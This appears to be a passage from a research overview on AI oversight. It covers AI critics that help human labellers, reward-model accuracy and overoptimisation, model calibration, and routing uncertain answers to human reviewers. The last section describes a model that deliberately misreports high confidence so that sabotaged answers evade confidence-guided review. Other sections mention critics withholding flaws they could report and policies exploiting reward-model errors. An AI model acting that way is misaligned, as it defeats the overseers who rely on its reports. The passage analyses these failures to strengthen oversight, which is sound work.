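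Suppose 90% of people prefer A, but each judgment has a 20% chance of being recorded the wrong way round, perhaps because people click carelessly. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the comparisons. With a 10% error rate, it wins 82%. Random errors shrink A's margin, but A still gets the higher score as long as the error rate is below 50%. Developers can compensate by collecting more labels, though telling a 74% majority from an even split takes roughly twice as many comparisons as it does for an 82% majority. They can reduce the number of labels they need by choosing comparisons about which the reward model is uncertain.

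More labels don't help when many people make the same mistake. Suppose program B is tidier than program A but has a subtle bug. People who notice the bug prefer A 90% of the time, and people who miss it prefer B 90% of the time. If 60% miss it, A wins only 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of the comparisons. A million more comparisons would still rank B above A, and the reward model may learn to give high scores to tidy programs with this kind of bug. If a critique reveals the bug to half of the people who would have missed it, A wins 66% of the comparisons and ranks above B.

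| Judgments | A wins | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% random error | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% random error | 74% | 1.05 |
| 60% of people miss the bug | 42% | −0.32 |
| 30% of people miss the bug | 66% | 0.66 |

A critique is therefore most valuable where it removes a systematic error, but it can also introduce one. If a critic makes the same false objection to every program written in a certain style, the people who believe it will all make the same mistake. McAleese and colleagues give this as a reason their assumption about the later links might fail.

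### Whether critiques improve people's judgments

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise what a text says about some topic and to criticise such summaries. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. The critiques helped them find about 50% more flaws, mostly minor ones. With the critiques, they found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without them.

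Someone who reads eight objections may accept a few that are wrong, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged 71% of the labellers' objections valid when the labellers had critiques and 73% when they didn't, so critiques did not make labellers noticeably more gullible. Since the flaws were meant to mislead people, this is good evidence that critiques can remove systematic errors.

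McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of code instead of summaries. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and the researchers trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, on people's rankings of critiques of these programs. CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also invented more bugs and raised more trivial objections than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques covered serious problems about as well as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

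A critic that invents bugs can cancel out the benefit of finding real ones. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and reviewers working alone catch 40% of these bugs and never reject a sound program, so they misjudge 12 programs. With a critic's help they catch 70% of the bugs, but the critic also leads them to reject 10% of the sound programs. They now miss the bug in 6 programs and wrongly reject 8 sound ones, so they misjudge 14. A study that counted only the bugs they caught would report a large improvement.

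CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic flagged an answer, a person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time, compared with 6% when a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique. This comparison probably overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only the answers it flagged. If it had flagged half of the "flawless" answers, for example, the lowered ratings would amount to 12% of the total. The experiment also didn't independently check whether the lower ratings were right.

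Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and early attempts to improve people's comparisons with critiques were disappointing. Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help people choose between two summaries, and measured the choices against the combined judgment of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people improved the choices significantly, but the improvement from the model's critiques was within the noise. McAleese and colleagues had contractors choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. An early version of the critic model did not help them significantly.

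One explanation is that the researchers had to sample many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each. Critics have improved a lot since 2024, so these results are weak evidence about what current critics could do. But the results do show that people can find more flaws without getting better at the choices used to train a reward model.

A critic may also leave out flaws that it could have reported. Saunders and colleagues compared their models' ability to tell good summaries from bad ones with their ability to explain what was wrong. Larger models did not clearly close the gap between the two, which suggests that they left relevant knowledge out of their critiques. Honesty training might help, but neither study tried it.

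### Critiques that go to the model instead of a person

People will often be less capable than the models they oversee, so it matters whether a weak critic can help a strong model. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this without human judges in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model answered questions, a 3.8-billion-parameter version criticised the answers, and the larger model revised them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose from 50.51% to 51.99%, a difference of about three questions. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, it rose from 61.61% to 72.11%.

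These comparisons do not use equal compute. With a critic, the larger model writes two answers instead of one, and the smaller model also writes a critique. Jin and colleagues also report, for larger budgets, how often at least one of several final answers is right, which allows a rough correction. The table compares plain sampling with critique and revision when the larger model writes the same number of answers in both. The third test uses 60 competition mathematics problems from AIME and a different pair of models.

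| Answers by the larger model | GPQA Diamond: sampling / critique | IFEval: sampling / critique | AIME: sampling / critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.12 / 51.99 | 67.99 / 72.11 | 81.67 / 75.00 |
| 4 | 74.75 / 66.67 | 72.33 / 79.71 | 81.67 / 81.67 |
| 8 | 81.31 / 77.27 | 75.53 / 84.64 | 83.33 / 81.67 |
| 16 | 83.84 / 86.36 | 77.82 / 88.05 | 86.67 / 85.00 |

After the correction, critiques still do much better than sampling on IFEval, but they lead only at the largest budget on GPQA Diamond and never lead on AIME. The correction favors sampling, which gets twice as many final answers and so more chances to be right. But it shows that the original comparison can't separate the value of the critique from the value of a second attempt.

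A better control would have the larger model revise its answer without a critique, which Jin and colleagues did not try. They did try bad critiques, choosing ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one where they could find any. With 16 final answers on IFEval, the score was 77.82% without critiques, 90.76% with ordinary critiques and 87.99% with bad ones. Most of the gain on IFEval may therefore come from rereading the instructions. On GPQA Diamond, bad critiques removed the whole gain, so the content of the critique mattered there. Saunders and colleagues tested revision without a critique in their study of summaries, and concluded that critiques may not be competitive when compute is equal.

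Jin and colleagues also trained the larger model to answer as though it had already read a critique. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74%. On 121 science questions, a smaller pair of models rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67% but ended at 39.26%. Using the test questions to pick the peak makes such gains look larger. The training also needed an answer key, because it kept only critiques that were followed by a correct revised answer.

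A critic that helps a model revise its answers isn't necessarily a good judge of them. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics on mathematics problems and rewarded them only for the results of the revision. Rewarding correct final answers made a critic too cautious, and it left many wrong answers alone. Giving a higher reward for correcting wrong answers made it too aggressive, and it also led the revising model to abandon right answers. In both cases, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding correct verdicts, then adding the reward for revisions.

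A comment such as "check the boundary case" may be enough for a capable model to repair its answer, but a person choosing between two answers needs to know whether either one gets that case wrong.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes a critique before giving its verdict, instead of only producing a score. In principle, this gives developers more to check and the policy more to learn from. But the usual training rewards the model for picking the answer people preferred, regardless of the reasons in its critique.

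When there are only two answers to choose from, a correct verdict is weak evidence that the reasons behind it are sound. If a reward model can correctly judge 60% of comparisons and picks at random on the rest, its verdict will be correct in 80% of cases. A quarter of those correct verdicts are due to chance, and training rewards the critiques that came with them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to reward the reasons too. They had 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which came with a critique written by a person. From these critiques, one helper model learns to list the key points that a good critique of two given answers should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With m, u and e for the three counts, the critique's score is

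q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that matches three points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. A false statement lowers the score more than an omission does, which is sensible because critics often invent flaws. The reward is zero for a wrong verdict and 1 + λq for a right one, where λ sets how much the reasons count. The helper models can also write and check such lists for the other 48,000 comparisons, and the finished reward model works without them.

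To measure the problem, the researchers took the comparisons that a reward model judged correctly and had GPT-5.5 check the model's critique against a person's. With Gemma3-12B as the reward model, 25.8% of the correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques when training did not reward the reasons, and 17.1% when it did. Average accuracy on seven reward-model benchmarks was also slightly higher when training rewarded the reasons, at 70.3% compared with 68.2%.

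Even after this training, about one in six correct verdicts had a critique that did not match the human one. Some of these critiques may be fine, because people can prefer the same essay for different good reasons and this measure counts only the recorded ones. The rest are a concern because the policy will produce answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model that scores the better of two proofs higher only because it is longer will later give a high score to a long, wrong proof.

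*EnGRICH* also varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping the same 60,000 comparisons and labels, and more critiques gave better reward models. This supports the idea that critiques can improve reward models without the second link, since they helped without changing any judgment. The best evidence here for the second link itself comes from CriticGPT. People agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that lower agreement had produced a worse reward model. They did not test this separately, and the two sets of programs also differed in other ways.

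### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by how often it picks the better of two answers. The benefit of this accuracy is easier to show for choosing among answers than for training. In best-of-N selection, a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark produced larger gains from best-of-N selection in code and mathematics. The policy does not change in this test, so it cannot learn the reward model's weaknesses.

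*RewardBench 2* (2025) compared best-of-N selection with reinforcement learning. Some reward models that started from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection but lagged behind in reinforcement learning. Even when the reward model was well matched, a higher benchmark score made little difference to the policy. Six such reward models scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4.

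One reason is that accuracy measures only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the policy's current answers, even if the model ranks them perfectly. Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, with true values of 0, 0.5 and 1.

- The first reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, so it gets all three pairs in the right order. The best answer is only 0.01 above average.
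- The second scores them 0.2, 0 and 1. It gets one pair wrong, but the best answer is 0.6 above average.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push towards an answer is proportional to how far its score exceeds the average, so training with the second reward model initially pushes towards the best answer 60 times as strongly. Developers could multiply the first model's scores by 60, but this would also magnify any noise in them.

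The same paper shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model may separate a weak policy's answers well but give nearly equal scores to a strong policy's. A benchmark that scores reward models on a fixed set of answers can't detect this. So if critiques only help people tell apart answers that the policy no longer writes, the better judgments may do little for training.

Li and colleagues then used each reward model to train a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter policy model for 100 steps.

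| Reward model | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 67.44 | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| RM-NLHF, an earlier method with human critiques | 67.21 | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| EnGRICH | 70.32 | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

The most accurate reward model trained the best policy on all three tests, which supports the third link. The comparison is fairly clean because the reward models share a base model and training data. But the table gives only one result for each method, and 100 steps of policy training may be too few to expose the reward model's weaknesses.

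### How far a better score can go

A policy can still exploit whatever errors remain in a better reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this with a trick that avoids the cost of human labels. A "gold" reward model takes the place of people and labels the comparisons. The researchers fit a second reward model, the proxy, to these labels, train a policy against the proxy, and follow the policy's gold score. The gold score rises at first and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the curve is

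R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the proxy.

The peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that. With α = 3 and β = 1, the gold score peaks at 7.4 when d is 7.4 and is back to zero when d is 20. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.75, the peak moves to d = 20 and its height doubles to 15. So a modest improvement in the reward model can raise the gold score a lot, but only if developers stop near the peak. In the experiment, they can use the gold score to decide when to stop. With human judges, they have to collect new judgments to decide, and these may contain the same systematic errors as the old ones.

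It is also unclear how much additional data would help. The 2022 study varied the number of comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the study found no explicit law for the effect of this number, although it did find one for the size of the reward model. The study also could not measure the effect of mistakes that people share, because the gold model labelled the comparisons.

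Methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, also suffer from overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits their results well when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not stop the decline in performance.

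### Where people are the only standard

Many of the clearest gains are on tasks with checkable answers. Xi and colleagues trained their critics with an answer key, Jin and colleagues used one to select critiques, and *RM-Bench* measured its gains on code and mathematics. On these tasks, a developer can often reward the policy for passing the check. A good set of tests then partly replaces a critic, which is useful mainly for faults that the tests miss.

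Critiques would be more valuable for essays, advice or research plans, where human judgment is the only standard, but it is hard to tell whether a judgment there has become more accurate or just moved towards the critic's opinion. *EnGRICH* shows how results can differ between tests that use a language model as judge (AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard) and IFEval, where a program can check whether a response follows the instructions. With the reward model that learned from verdicts alone, the policy gained four points on Arena-Hard and lost one on IFEval. One point is only about six prompts and may be noise, but a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have had no reason to check whether the policy had become worse at following instructions.

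Planted flaws partly solve this problem because they provide a known answer, even for summaries and essays. But like model organisms, they may differ from natural flaws, and a critic can learn the difference. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

### Blind spots that critic and policy share

A critic built from the same model as the policy may miss the same things. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to do both jobs so that the critic could recognise any mistake the writer could. This helps expose flaws that the model can recognise but hasn't reported, though not flaws it can't recognise. Studies of correlated errors have found that models from the same developer are also more likely to choose the same wrong answers.

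Even closely related models can make different mistakes. McAleese and colleagues trained a classifier from the same model family as their critics to tell whether a program contained an inserted bug. On the 10% of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Writing critiques and classifying programs therefore seem to fail on partly different cases.

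The person or model that checks the result can share the critic's blind spots too. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained critics on scores, reasons and revised answers written by GPT-5. They report that the critic's revisions improved 73% of answers and made fewer than 7% worse, as judged by GPT-5. If GPT-5 overlooks some kind of error, the critic has no examples of it to learn from, and the judge won't penalise a revision that leaves it in. The researchers compared GPT-5's scores with those of two models from other developers, but they discarded the cases where the three disagreed, which are the most likely to reveal a blind spot.

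Training a policy against a critic makes any blind spot shared by the critic and the people it assists more important. Suppose the policy's answers contain 100 flaws, and the critic and these people can see only half of them. Training removes 90% of the visible flaws and none of the others. The critic now finds 5 flaws instead of 50, an apparent improvement of 90%. But 55 flaws remain, so the real improvement is 45%, and nobody in the process can see 50 of them. A second critic from the same family would probably produce the same figure as the first. Developers are more likely to find the other 50 if they set aside some answers for specialists to examine without the critic's help, and plant kinds of flaws that the critic's training did not include.

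## Model uncertainty and where humans should look

People can check only a small share of what AI models produce. If a model is less confident where it is more likely to be wrong, overseers can use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Progress on calibration would then help oversight, but not the reverse. The benefit also depends on reviewers correcting the errors in the answers they check, and on the model not hiding anything.

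### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. It discriminates if its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

A model's confidence helps reviewers find errors only if it tends to be lower on wrong answers, which calibration alone does not guarantee. Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and people have time to review 200. The first model states 90% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives reviewers no reason to pick one answer over another, so they will find about 20 errors. The second model has 80 of its errors among its 200 least confident answers, so reviewers who check those 200 will find 80.

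The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate

Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The first model scores 0, which is perfect. For discrimination, researchers use AUROC, here comparing the confidence of right and wrong answers. The first model scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The second scores about 0.83 if it uses only two levels of confidence.

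### When to ask a human

If an error costs C and a review costs c, a review is worthwhile when the probability of error p satisfies

p × C > c.

With an error cost of 50 and a review cost of 2, overseers should review any answer that is more than 4% likely to be wrong. This assumes that reviewers correct every error they are sent. If they correct only half, the threshold rises to 8%.

In the example, 40% of the second model's 200 doubtful answers are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the other 800, so the rule selects only those 200. The reviews cost 400 and the 20 remaining errors cost 1,000, for a total of 1,400. Without review, the errors would cost 5,000. For the first model, the rule selects all 1,000 answers, since each is 10% likely to be wrong. If reviewers have time to check only 200 of them, the total is about 4,400.

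The rule needs calibrated numbers. If the second model gave 97% confidence on its doubtful answers and 99% on the rest, no answer's stated chance of error would exceed the 4% threshold, and all 100 errors would get through. Developers can fix this fairly easily by checking a sample of answers and replacing "97%" with the observed 60%. Relabelling would not help with the first model, because it gives every answer the same number.

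### Training models to state their confidence

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had language models judge whether their own answers were true, and used the probability the models assigned to "true" as a measure of confidence. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that training on human preferences could damage a model's calibration.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried to avoid such damage by rewarding calibration directly. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

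a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of success. The form of the penalty matters. With a logarithmic penalty instead, an honest 50% guess would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

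The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. Accuracy was 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with a reward for correct answers alone. The table compares four sources of confidence on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
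|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model, ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated by the model, calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward improved both the calibration of the model's stated confidence and how well it ranked errors. But on HotpotQA, token probabilities ranked errors slightly better than the improved statements did, despite being about as badly calibrated as the ordinary model's statements. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the calibration reward and a separate classifier both had a calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the calibration reward. Comparing calibration alone would miss this difference in ranking, which matters most to a reviewer with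 a fixed budget.

Damani and colleagues do not report how many errors a reviewer would catch. If confidence on right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.69, about 41 of the 100 errors in the earlier example would be among the 200 least confident answers. That is twice as many as random review would find, but about half as many as in the favourable case.

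### Error rates at fixed review budgets

Studies of selective prediction measure this more directly. In these studies, a system accepts its more confident answers and defers the rest to a person or another model. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tests this on 1,218 answers, and *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) tests it on about 5,000 clinical predictions. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI rater check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini and sent its least confident ratings to people.

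| Task | Share deferred | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, accepted answers | Share of errors deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence inference | 20% | 7.3% | 2.6% | 72% |
| Orthopaedic predictions | 28% | 28.5% | 15.6% | 60% |
| Fact-checking | 15% | 12.3% | 7.6% | 47% |

(Some figures follow from the reported counts and accuracies.)

Random deferral would send humans only 20%, 28% and 15% of the errors, so deferring by uncertainty sent them two to four times as many in all three cases. The accepted answers still contain many errors, though. Nearly one in six accepted orthopaedic predictions was wrong, which may be too many for a clinic.

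The table also shows only where the errors went. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, makes the general point that a deferral rate does not show what happens to the deferred cases. In the evidence study, the deferred cases went to a second model, Gemma 4 31B-it, and the study claims no gain in accuracy over using the first model alone. In the orthopaedic study, the clinicians' corrections are hypothetical.

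Jain and colleagues compared an AI rater with people on the 280 ratings the AI was least sure about. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, so about 111 were wrong. People, deciding by majority vote, were right on 71.3% of the same sentences. Replacing the AI's ratings with theirs removed about 30 errors on balance and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same data, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

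Even so, choosing the right cases was essential. People's accuracy across all the sentences was 80.6%, lower than the AI's. If their ratings had replaced 280 of the AI's at random, overall accuracy would have fallen by about one percentage point.

### When reviewers miss what they are sent

Answers that are difficult for a model may also be difficult for people. Suppose reviewers correct 90% of the errors in randomly chosen answers but only 30% of those in the second model's uncertain answers. They would then correct 24 of the 80 errors in the uncertain answers, compared with 18 of 20 under random review. Reviewing the uncertain answers would give them four times as many errors to correct, but they would correct only a third more.

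Reviewers can also replace right answers with wrong ones. In simulations for an environmental monitoring task, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found an accuracy of 92.7% without review, 91.3% with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, and 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time. A system designed for perfect reviewers may therefore be less accurate than one with no reviewers.

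Better assistance can recover some of the benefit. When Jain and colleagues gave people the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. When people saw the AI's verdict with its confidence or reasoning, they relied on it too much and did worse on the cases it got wrong. In a later round with more practised reviewers, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. So a confidence score can help decide which cases people should review, but can still worsen their judgments if they see it during the review.

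Some errors are also easier to correct than others. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by

(probability of error × ease of correction × impact) / cost of review.

They tested this on 720 constructed answers, half of them wrong, with a budget of 144 reviews. When answers were ranked by risk alone, almost every reviewed answer was wrong, but only about 43 of those errors could be corrected mechanically from the available evidence, compared with 102 under the new ranking. But among the error types they examined closely, the new ranking put every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence at the bottom of the queue, because such errors are hard to repair. It also left more serious errors unreviewed overall. For safety, people may most need to see the errors that are hard to correct, if only to stop anyone from acting on them.

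### Agents on long tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps before it produces anything to review. If each of 20 steps were independently 99% reliable, the whole task would succeed 82% of the time. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that errors at different steps are linked, so multiplying confidence across steps can give the wrong probability of success.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested when an agent's confidence starts to predict whether it will succeed. Five open models answered difficult research questions by searching the web, and stated their confidence at every step. At the last step, this confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the measures tested exceeded 0.60. Early confidence often referred to a line of search that the agent later abandoned.

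The agents were also badly overconfident. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. At the end, the calibration error was still 0.34, even though the ranking was good.

If overseers flagged every finished run with less than 90% confidence, they would catch 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs would be failures. Because 62% of all runs failed, these averages imply that overseers would have to review just over half of the runs. Roughly a third of the runs they accepted would still be failures.

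Waiting until the end is acceptable when an agent only reads web pages, but less so when it can delete files or send payments. On a set of command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects, confidence measured halfway through was more informative, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest that agents change direction less often on such tasks because earlier actions constrain later ones. Early warnings may therefore work better on tasks where they matter more, but an AUROC of 0.7 is too weak to be the only safeguard against an irreversible action.

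### Choosing which comparisons to label

Uncertainty can also help decide which human judgments to collect for training reward models. The simplest approach is to send the comparisons a reward model is unsure about to a better judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time and the judge alone 92.3%.

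| Share of comparisons sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |

A reward model may be unsure because the comparison is unlike its training data, or because people disagree about the two answers. A better judge can help in the first case but not much in the second, so Xu and colleagues measured how far each comparison was from the training data instead of simply selecting those where the two answers scored closest. Their judge was a language model, and human judges might not help as much on the same comparisons.

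Active learning also uses the new labels to train the model. Choosing by uncertainty has worked less well here. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) selected prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large predicted difference in reward. For models of up to seven billion parameters, judges preferred the trained model's answers no more often than after random selection, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. The method did prevent some severe losses of general ability in the weakest model.

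*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared more ways of choosing pairs of answers. Fine-tuning on the most uncertain pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Two new methods, which select pairs where one answer is probably much better than the other, raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than models trained on 60,000 random ones.

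This is likely because the most uncertain pairs often contain two answers of similar quality, so labelling them reveals little about what makes an answer good. A language model supplied the labels in these experiments too, so the savings in human effort are extrapolated. The results still show that the cases most worth checking for errors may differ from those most worth labelling for training.

### Unfamiliar inputs and misunderstood goals

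Overseers most need a warning when a model is given something new, which is also when its confidence is least reliable. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other tasks. The AUROC fell only from 0.69 to 0.68, so the confidence remained about as useful for ranking answers even though the numbers were wrong. Another method, a classifier trained on mathematics, did not hold up as well. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.55 on other tasks, barely better than chance.

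Overseers can watch for this by reviewing a small random sample of confident answers. In the opening example, they might use 40 of their 200 reviews to check some of the 800 answers the second model was sure about. They would normally expect to find one error. Finding six would suggest that the error rate among confident answers had risen from 2.5% to around 15%, and that the ranking was no longer safe to use.

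A model can also be sure of its answer but wrong about what the user wanted. Suppose someone tells an agent to clear out old files, meaning duplicates, and the agent deletes everything more than a year old. It may be 99% confident that it did this correctly, and be right, but that confidence covers only the task as it understood it. To warn the user, the agent would also have to be uncertain about what the instruction meant, which is the idea behind active value learning.

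Calibration training doesn't produce this kind of uncertainty, because it rewards the model for predicting whether its answer matches the answer key. If the key contains people's mistakes, a perfectly calibrated model will be confident in answers that repeat them. Jain and colleagues argue that AI systems are unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. This is one reason to keep people involved even where AI raters are more accurate.

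### Honest errors and deliberate misreports

All of this evidence concerns honest errors, where the model has no reason to hide its uncertainty. A model trying to get a harmful answer past review could state high confidence.

Suppose the second model adds five sabotaged answers to its 1,000 and claims 99% confidence in each. Reviewers who check the 200 least confident answers will see none of them, whereas reviewers who choose 200 at random would see one on average. Review guided by the model's own confidence can therefore be worse than random review when the model deliberately misreports that confidence. Calibration statistics would hardly reveal the problem, because the error rate among the confident answers would rise only from 2.5% to about 3.1%.

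Training for honest self-report might reduce this risk, but a good calibration score does not show that it has. The score comes mostly from ordinary questions, on which even a deceptive model would benefit from reporting its confidence accurately.

Random checks give some protection. If reviewers check forty of the confident answers at random, they have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the five sabotaged ones. Over ten such batches the chance rises to about 92%, though reviewers would still have to recognise the sabotage. Detection that may take several batches comes too late to prevent a single catastrophic action. Overseers therefore also need to choose some cases by criteria that don't depend on the model's stated confidence, such as the harm an action could do, and to require review of the most dangerous actions at every confidence level.
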